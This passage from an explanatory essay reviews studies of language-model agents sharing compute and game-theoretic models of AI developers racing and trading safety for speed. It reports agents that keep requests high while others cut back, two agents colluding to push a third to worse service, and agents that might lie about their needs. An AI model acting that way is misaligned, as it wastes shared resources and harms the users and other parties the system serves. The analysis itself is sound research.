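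An agent that wanted only its own compute should always ask for 8. If the other four ask for 4 each, an agent that raises its request from 4 to 8 gets about 5.6 instead of 4, while each of the others drops from 4 to about 2.8. An agent also gets more by asking for 8 when the others ask for more or less than 4. For selfish agents, then, this is a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

Huang and colleagues varied only how the prompts described the agents' goals:

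| Prompt | Main goal | Second goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own task first | Quality of the agent's own task | Avoid overloading the server | Greatest loss of compute |
| System first | Avoid overloading the server | Quality of the agent's own task | Smaller loss |
| No stated priority | Both goals together | None | Smaller loss |

No prompt eliminated the overload. After each round, the agents received a report on how much compute the server had allocated and how much it had cut, but some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to reduce theirs.

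The overload under the own-task-first prompt is unsurprising given the payoffs. The system-first result is more interesting, because all five agents had the same main goal and an equal split of 4 each was easy to work out. But each agent also had a second goal that concerned only its own task, so an agent that expected the others to cut back could keep its request high and satisfy both goals. This resembles the game of chicken more than a pure failure to coordinate. The experiment was small, with five agents and three repetitions of each condition, and the agents could not negotiate a division directly.

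In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the agents did not compete for compute. One agent divided a market report for a coffee shop among three others, and a separate language model scored the overlap in their work from 1 to 10. In half of the 18 trials, the three agents saw only their own assignments, and in the other half they also saw the customer's original request.

| Customer's request | Workers see only their assignments | Workers also see the request |
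|---|---|---|
| Clear, with three sections | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Suited to two workers | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Open-ended | 2.7 | 3.3 |

These averages, calculated from the individual scores, show that extra information could make duplication worse. Workers who know the whole task may each try to do more of it. Huang and colleagues describe duplication as consistently higher when workers saw the request, but for the clear request it was the same whether or not they saw it. Overlap was largest when the task needed only two workers but the agent in charge also gave work to the third. With three trials in each cell, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. None of these workers stood to gain from repeating another's work, so this waste looks more like miscoordination than anything in the compute experiment does.

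### Whether more capable agents do worse together

Two studies from George Washington University suggest that better reasoning can hurt when AI agents compete for a limited resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it isn't too crowded. In their main comparison, four agents shared two units of a resource and couldn't communicate. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and no more than two agents did so, or if it held back and more than two requested one. Otherwise it lost a point.

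Larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. If every agent had flipped a coin, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents reasoning in similar ways from the same history and so making the same choice at the same time. If so, unpredictability works as a safety mechanism, as it does for the four agents and their server.

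The coin flip is a harsh standard, though, because agents score better by abandoning it. If the other three flip coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting a unit but only one time in eight by holding back. Agents that chose independently and tried to maximise their own scores would settle at requesting a unit about 65 per cent of the time, overloading the system in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

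Even the gap between larger and smaller models is uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson warn, their runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. In a separate test with three agents and one unit, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent for agents told to be cautious. But across the whole study, the longest stretch without getting anything averaged 73.5 rounds for the agents that made the fewest requests. It wouldn't matter which agents went without if they had a common goal, but each of these agents was trying to maximise its own score.

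Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a larger experiment with much smaller models. Seven agents, built on models of 124 million to 410 million parameters such as GPT-2, shared one to six places over 500 rounds. Each model forecast demand from the recent history, and each agent then tended either to follow its model's forecast or to do the opposite. Johnson added three features one at a time: differences between the models, learning from results, and the ability to form groups. The runs were repeated with 20 random starting points.

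When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, these additions generally led to more overload than agents that flipped coins did. When there were places for more than half, the more sophisticated agents did better and almost never overloaded the system. This is largely because the agents that could form groups usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner. Three agents acting together are enough to overload a system with two places, but they fit into one with four or more.

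Johnson also found that some agents did well while the system failed. With only one place, the system was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet agents in the favoured group won 84.2 per cent of the time. But agents also won a point for holding back during an overload. They could use the resource successfully in at most 8.5 per cent of rounds, so most of the favoured group's wins came from holding back.

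Johnson's main experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, because it varied diversity, learning and group formation but not how intelligent the models were. Johnson also gave the coin-flippers an advantage by setting their chance of making a request to the number of places divided by the number of agents. For the effect of more capable models, Johnson relies on the earlier study with Mori, which has the problems already described. The finding that scarcity determines whether diversity and learning help is better supported than the claim that smarter agents do worse.

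Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes tests in which language-model agents shared a network's capacity or acted as firms deciding how much to produce. When the prompts covered several rounds and presented the situation as one where all could gain, the agents tended to cooperate and did not settle into a Nash equilibrium. The results depended on the prompts and the models, which is consistent with the large effect of personality in Mori and Johnson's study. It is therefore too early to generalize about how AI agents treat a shared resource.

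### What helps, and when

The best remedy depends on whether the agents really share a goal and how much they know about each other's needs. Fixed turns work perfectly in the four-agent example because every agent has a task every minute. If an agent sometimes has nothing to do, its turn is wasted. The next table gives the expected number of completed tasks when each agent has a task with a given probability. It compares fixed turns, where three agents may use the server each minute, with announcements, where the agents first tell each other who has a task and one waits if all four do.

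| Chance that an agent has a task | Everyone with a task sends it | Fixed turns | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 2.70 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Fixed turns do worse than no coordination when demand is light, but better once each agent has a task more than about 63 per cent of the time. Announcements do at least as well as either in every row, but they depend on honesty. An agent that cared only about its own tasks might falsely claim to have one to reserve a place.

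Communication also takes time, and agents can exploit it. Johnson's examples include medical devices from different manufacturers that share a wireless channel and may have to act before they can consult anyone. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may fail among many if agents learn to get ahead by flooding the channel with messages.

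A quota enforced by the server doesn't require agents to share a goal or be honest. In Huang and colleagues' compute experiment, a limit of 4 teraflops for each agent would have made overload impossible, regardless of the prompts. But equal quotas can waste compute when agents' needs differ. If the voice agent needs only 2 teraflops and the video agent could use 6, equal limits leave 2 teraflops idle.

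Lee and colleagues suggest limits or priority queues for cases where well-resourced users' agents keep taking scarce places. But agents can exploit a queue if they can change its order. In another of Huang and colleagues' simulations, three agents competed for cheap hours on a graphics processor and could move one another up the queue. Two of them sometimes favoured each other and pushed the third towards slower or more expensive service. Agents that cooperate closely on a shared target can also harm outsiders.

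Prices suit cases where users' needs differ and each user knows only its own. In the earlier example of two research groups that share 10 racks of chips, a charge of 2 units of output per rack would lead them to request the best division, 7 and 3. This works even if each group cares only about its own output, as long as it bears the charge and can't influence the price. However, payments can waste resources, as in the bidding example, where agents burned coins they could have used for production. A company can avoid this by giving its agents tokens that are good only for bidding.

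A coordinator can settle disputes that agents can't settle between themselves. Huang and colleagues had three agents plan a festival for communities with different customs, two of which wanted the same half-hour at midday. In one run, a fourth agent only summarised the positions, and the agreement score was still 3 out of 10 after ten rounds. In another, the fourth agent could arbitrate. One community moved its performance to the afternoon, and the score reached 9 by the sixth round. But a coordinator needs authority that every agent accepts, and it can make mistakes. One coordinator, for example, gave work to a third agent on a job that needed only two.

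All these remedies require someone to foresee the problem. Drawing on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work, Manheim writes that people can coordinate to limit overuse only when they anticipate or notice a conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. Foreseeing a conflict may be harder when agents share a goal, because a designer who has given them all the same instructions has less reason to expect one.

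When agents can't communicate and nobody can assign places, deliberately choosing at random is still better than all reasoning their way to the same answer. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model do the high-level reasoning and leaving the final decision partly to chance.

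## How a race makes developers spend less on safety than they want to

AI agents with the same goal waste a shared resource mostly because they can't coordinate. Each company competing for a lead may also gain by spending less on safety. How much safety the companies give up depends on how close the race is, how many companies are in it, what they know about each other and how much they want to win.

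### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which it assumes would be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works safely. Otherwise, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

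A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". It measures how much more a team values its own safe success than a rival's, and it can be high even if the teams don't dislike each other. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A lab that values its own safe success three times as much as a rival's has an *e* of two thirds.

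Suppose that every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then have almost an *s* − Δ chance of a safe success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Overtaking therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

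The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it settles at

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if the leader wins | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
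| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

When *e* is 0.4, both teams would prefer total safety, which would raise the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.6. But if the leader chose total safety, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and get a payoff of almost 0.8. The leader gives up half of its safety to prevent this, which creates a 50 per cent chance of disaster even though the follower never overtakes.

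A bigger lead makes the leader safer, which gives some support to developers who say they need a lead to be careful. But by the same formula, a follower that narrows the gap for the sake of safety makes the leader less safe. If the follower halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the same team still wins.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means the race depends more on ability than on taking risks.

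If no team knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap.

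The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, and lower enmity always reduces it. Letting teams see each other's capabilities often increases the danger, because two teams that find out they are close will race harder. But in the last row, where enmity is low and ability matters less, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

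Adding teams always increases the danger if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, or everybody's. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger once capability matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

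The finding that information is dangerous has not held up well. It came from a model in which the team with the slightest advantage is certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) models two competitors in a race where a small advantage only improves the odds of winning. Learning about a rival then makes competitors more careful if they find they are far apart and less careful if they find they are close. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decided the race, and it was often safer in less decisive races.

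### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Developers can't use the same compute and researchers' time for both speed and safety. This trade-off is central to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between the two. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", or existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. Being first is extremely valuable, and doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

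An example with invented numbers and simple formulas gives the same pattern. In the example, identical firms share a pool of resources equally. A firm that spends *x* on speed has a chance of *x*/(1 + *X*) of being first, where *X* is what all the firms together spend on speed. The 1 in the denominator means there is some chance that nobody succeeds. If the winner has put a share *z* of its budget into speed, the chance of doom is also *z*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom is worth −1 to everyone.

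Winning is therefore worth (1 − *z*) − *z*, or 1 − 2*z*, on average, and each firm also risks doom at the hands of a rival. A firm keeps moving money into speed until a little more no longer raises its expected payoff. When all *n* firms have done this, each with a budget of *R*, the share *z* solves

(3*n* − 1)*z*² − (*n* − 1 − 4/*R*)*z* − 1/*R* = 0.

The arrival of AGI is worth (1 − *z*)/*n* − *z* to a firm that doesn't yet know who will win, as the last column of the table shows.

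| Firms | Chance of doom if AGI arrives, pool of 3 | Chance of doom if AGI arrives, pool of 30 | Value of AGI to each firm, pool of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 23% | 21% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 6 | 27% | 29% | −0.17 |

Splitting the same pool of resources among more firms makes AGI more dangerous, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found. When a lone firm holds back, AGI comes later or not at all, but when one of six firms holds back, a rival will probably build it instead. The cautious firm therefore gives up most of its chance at the prize and avoids little of the danger.

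The paper also identifies a critical number of firms, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In the example, this number is three. With six firms and a pool of 30, each firm expects −0.15 from racing. If one of them put its whole budget into safety while the others kept racing, it would expect −0.25. If all six did so, each would get 0. Dziuda explained in an article by the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

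If this is right, executives can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. They can also sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone would leave each of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the same article.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the paper's model, but they lower the risk of doom below the critical number of firms and raise it above that number. In the table, a pool ten times as large lowers the risk for one or two firms and raises it for four or six. When resources are scarce, AGI might never arrive, which gives two firms that expect to benefit from it a reason to hurry. A bigger budget lets them spend more on safety. With six firms, the chance that nobody succeeds offers some protection from doom, but more money removes that chance and leaves only the uncertainty over which firm wins.

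Limiting compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, though, resources have a fairly small effect unless there is only one firm. Going from two firms to six has a larger effect than multiplying the pool of resources by ten.

### What one firm's caution does to its rivals

UChicago Harris reports that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer approach, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In an example with two firms and a pool of 30, if one firm irrevocably cuts its spending on speed by a quarter, the other's best response is to cut its own by about 8 per cent.

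| | Before | After one firm commits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom if AGI arrives | 21% | 18% |
| Expected payoff of the committed firm | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| Expected payoff of its rival | 0.160 | 0.224 |

The rival slows because losing is less dangerous now that the other firm is less likely to cause a disaster. Both firms gain, but the rival gains far more, so each would rather the other slowed first. But a firm that went too far and cut its spending on speed by half would end up with 0.150, less than it started with.

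The firm must make a commitment it can't take back. Once the rival has slowed down, the firm would do better by returning almost to its old speed. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down.

Rivals don't always respond so helpfully. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three labs that choose how much of their compute to put into capability research, with the share for safety research fixed at 5 per cent. When all three race, they put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule makes all three cut theirs almost to nothing, the risk falls to 6 per cent.

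Gan also found that a small slowdown can make rivals speed up. With three labs, this happens if the winner's prize is less than three times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. A developer considering slowing down alone would need to know a lot about its rivals' finances to predict how they would respond. The simulation's figures also depend on its starting point of 75 per cent, which is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement.

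### Racing without hostility

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries with no enmity between them. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than a half.

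Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 5.2 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 8.8 − *c* | 7 − *c* |

Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace brings an extra 1.8 and costs *c*. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, though each would get 7 instead of 6 if neither did. If *c* is 3, they are in a stag hunt, and a country that trusts its rival to stay at the baseline pace will do the same.

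If the rival is accelerating, *c* appears in both cells of the right-hand column and cancels out, so accelerating is better by 1.8 however great the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to make a much stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe never affects the decision to wait or deploy. That would be true if a player's own choice made no difference to the danger. In the RAND model, a player's choice makes no difference once the rival is accelerating only because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger. If it added another 2, staying at the baseline pace would bring 5.2 − *c* and accelerating only 5 − *c*, so the size of the danger would again affect the decision.

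The countries in this model race without disliking each other, and each is glad to get AGI second if it can't be first. But the difference between the two payoffs, *A* − *B*, has the same effect as enmity. If the payoffs were equal, neither country would accelerate alone, just as Armstrong's teams choose total safety when enmity, *e*, is 0.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with a chance *p* in each round that AGI doesn't arrive. Until it does, each country earns *C* per round if both stay at the baseline pace, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

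((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the numbers above and *c* at 1, *C* has to exceed *F* by 0.8 if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any given round, but only by about 0.09 if that chance is 10%. Restraint should therefore get harder as AGI seems to get closer. The condition is hard for companies to meet because a cautious developer has to earn more before AGI arrives than one that pulls ahead. Companies that sell access to their newest models seem more likely to earn more by pulling ahead.

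### How many rivals are most dangerous

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper on budgets, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the 2025 model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and those with looser restrictions have better odds of winning.

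A player's temptation to loosen its restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π)),

where *N* is the number of players and π is the value of the prize compared with the loss from a catastrophe. If π is a half, this comes to 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. A single player isn't tempted at all. Two rivals are therefore the worst case, at least while the prize is worth less than a catastrophe would cost. If it is worth more, the formula makes three rivals worse than two.

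The two results differ because the models treat danger differently. In Polborn's model, danger depends only on the loosest restrictions. A player that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else therefore creates all of the added danger, and it gains little from this when it has many competitors. In the example of firms dividing a pool, danger depends only on the winner's precautions, so a firm's caution has no effect on it when another firm wins. Real AI development probably falls in between, since a disaster could come from the leading developer or from a careless one further back.

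Gan gets both patterns from one model. If the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, each lab races harder as their number grows. With two labs, each puts 11 per cent of its compute into capability research. With three, each puts in 50 per cent, and with four, 95 per cent, which is the most it can. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the pressure to win the prize peaks at three labs, and beyond that each lab may slow down. Total risk still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five, because there were more labs.

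The number of racers isn't fixed either. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), a public policy paper, treats the race as a costly contest in which the winner takes everything. It concludes that only the most competitive teams would take part, so there would probably never be very many. If so, the practical question is whether two, three or five leading developers are safest, and the models disagree about that. They agree more about a single developer, which has less reason to cut corners because it has no rival to beat. But this leaves out the danger of one company controlling the technology.

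### If a small lead doesn't settle the race

The formula *s* = Δ/*e* holds only if the highest score always wins. If luck also matters, a leader may lose even if no rival undercuts it, and a follower may win without cutting its safety. A race is still more dangerous when small advantages decide it. Polborn shows that if a technological advantage is decisive enough, all players drop their restrictions completely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

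In Gan's simulation, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Making the contest half as sensitive to a head start reduces the share of compute used for research from 50 to 8 per cent and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. AI customers can switch suppliers when a better product comes out, so a commercial lead may be less decisive than race models assume. A lead in automating AI research could be much more decisive, because the automated research might widen the lead further.

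Gan tried to separate two causes of racing, the desire to win and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent, because the two causes multiply each other. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent. The results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that labs put half of their compute into research, which was used to work out how strong the contest must be.

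A race can also look worse in a model that doesn't assume a single winner. Emery and colleagues let the losers' systems cause disasters too, and found that the danger generally grew with the losers' share of responsibility for safety. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that have taken fewer precautions. Each side also relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own, as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions.

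### If safety doesn't cost much speed

Armstrong's teams lose one point of score for every point of safety. If they lose only *k* points instead, the follower must set its safety Δ/*k* below the leader's to overtake, and the same steps as before give *s* = Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 1, safety is 0.2 when *k* is 1, 0.4 when *k* is 0.5, and 1, the maximum, when *k* is 0.2. Reducing the score lost to precautions therefore has the same effect as reducing enmity, and it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. If a safety method makes a product better, *k* is negative and the developers will compete to use it.

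Requiring more safety spending can reduce risk less than one might expect. In Gan's model, when every lab's share of compute for safety was raised from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raised their share for research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most they could. The risk fell from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending, a common rule on speed would have cut it to 4 per cent.

Slowing down also has to make AI safer, which isn't automatic. In Gan's simulation, slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. Without that learning, a slower pace would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

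### If rivals can see and respond

In most of these models, developers choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*. The firms' top speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

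The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a single rate of disaster. The outcome changes at two thresholds for this rate, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. If *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

| Rate of disaster | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint from a level start |
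| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or restraint |
| Above 1 | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain here, even though the firms care only about profit. This contradicts the claim that the size of a catastrophe doesn't matter. In the middle range the firms face something close to a stag hunt, since both prefer restraint but neither can achieve it alone.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm whose internal models become visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In some cases, restraint holds only when the delay is short enough. In Armstrong's 2013 model, teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other, but they couldn't respond to what they learned. Because frontier developers can respond, the case for openness about capabilities is stronger than that model suggests.

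### If nobody knows the risk

All of these models assume that developers know how much danger their haste adds, or at least the odds. The history of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt that assumption. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. According to a history that Polborn quotes, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real question was whether the physicists' model was right. An early hydrogen bomb later produced two and a half times its predicted yield because its designers had wrongly treated one ingredient as nearly inert.

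Developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose that in the RAND example one country thinks *c* is 3 and the other thinks it is 1. The second country accelerates no matter what its rival does. If the first country knows this, it expects a payoff of 2.2 from staying at the baseline pace and 4 from accelerating, so it accelerates too. Similarly, in Polborn's model, all players end up with equally loose restrictions, and the most reckless player determines how loose they can be.

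## Mistrust and disagreement between developers with good intentions

In a stag hunt, a developer should slow down only if it expects its rivals to do the same, so it has to judge what they want. A developer that would slow down alongside a careful rival will keep racing if it suspects the rival of wanting to win whatever the risk. The rival may be racing because it has the same suspicion. Good intentions prevent this only if others can see and believe them. Even then, two developers that trust each other's motives may disagree about whose AI would be safe.

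### The security dilemma

Political scientists have mostly studied this kind of mistrust between states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt might fail to cooperate even though they all prefer the stag. One hunter might fear that another doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts a third. If a hunter voices such a fear, the others trust him less, and the hunt becomes more likely to fail.

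States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the British often overlooked that their fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade. People who don't see that their own weapons threaten others tend to treat other people's objections as a sign of guilt. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth," when a senator asked him whether a peaceful nation had any reason to fear the NATO treaty.

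An AI developer that buys chips to test its models for dangerous behaviour could also use them to train a bigger model, and its rivals can't tell from outside which it is doing. If the rivals buy more chips in response, the developer may conclude that they were racing all along.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell the two apart. For AI developers, the nearest equivalents are whether a small lead is decisive and whether rivals can tell safety work from an attempt to take the lead.

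| | A small lead is decisive | A developer that falls behind can catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell safety work from a dash | Most dangerous, since waiting is risky and nobody can show restraint | Mistrust remains, but developers can afford to wait and see |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Developers get a warning, but moving first is still tempting | Safest, since restraint is visible and mistakes are affordable |

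Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous case and most of history resembled the top right one. Today's commercial competition probably belongs in the top right too, but it could move to the left if automated AI research made leads harder to close.

Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest cause of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the earlier stag hunt between two developers, slowing alone was worth 0, and slowing was the better choice if the rival was more than 50 per cent likely to slow too. If slowing alone were worth 0.8, a 17 per cent chance would be enough. If it were worth −2, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. A company with a large, profitable business outside AI can therefore be more trusting than a start-up that would run out of money if it fell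 behind.

Too much trust is also dangerous. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War.

### How well-meaning rivals might recognise each other

Andrew Kydd replied in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states that want only security don't fight each other if they can recognise each other as such. On this view, conflict requires a state that is aggressive or wrongly believed to be. Well-meaning states can correct that mistake by taking steps that an aggressive state would be unwilling to take, such as reducing their weapons. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd modelled this kind of reassurance and found that it works if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation.

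*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version of the dilemma, usually a small test followed by a more important choice. In each round, both parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| Outcome for one party | If it is well-meaning | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It alone defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
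| It alone cooperates | −1 | −1 |

The payoffs in the first round are the same but multiplied by α, the size of the test. Each party knows its own type and thinks that the other is well-meaning with probability *t*. Suppose that well-meaning parties cooperate in the first round, hostile ones defect, and each party correctly infers the other's type in the second.

A hostile party could pretend to be well-meaning. Cooperating in the first round would cost it α, whatever the other party did, and with probability *t* it would gain 2 by exploiting a trusting partner in the second. It doesn't pretend if α is greater than 2*t*. A well-meaning party that cooperates gains α + 2 if the other is also well-meaning and loses α if the other is hostile. It takes the risk if *t*(α + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)α. When *t* is below a half, the test therefore works if

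2*t* < α < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Initial trust *t* | Smallest test that works | Largest test that works |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.040 | 0.042 |

Some test always works, however little the parties trust each other, which is Kydd's main argument against pessimists. But when trust is low, the range of tests that work is so narrow that real parties could easily miss it.

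Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. Medium-sized tests worked best, as the theory predicts. Well-meaning players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves in the smallest test. They made almost 85 per cent in the largest, but few people dared to cooperate. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a well-meaning partner, pairs of well-meaning players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time in medium-sized tests, although the theory predicts full cooperation in some of those tests. Unlike executives who have watched each other for years, the students were paired at random, but they also had clearer rules and better information than any executive has.

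Signing a joint statement is very weak evidence of an AI company's good intentions, because a company that only wanted to win might sign too. Halting all training would be very strong evidence. Delaying a valuable product by a month, or publishing a safety method that improves a rival's product, is somewhere in between. Rivals may still misread such a step, for instance by assuming that a delayed product wasn't ready. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) criticises the usual models for assuming that the meaning of costly signals is obvious, when people interpret them in light of what they already believe.

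### Why bargains fail

If racing is costly for everyone, companies should be able to find a deal that all of them prefer. Fearon (1995) posed this puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose companies A and B can race for a prize worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and racing costs each of them 10. Racing is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If they divided the prize instead, any share for A between 50 and 70 would leave both better off. This range is as wide as their combined costs, so a more dangerous race should leave more room for a deal.

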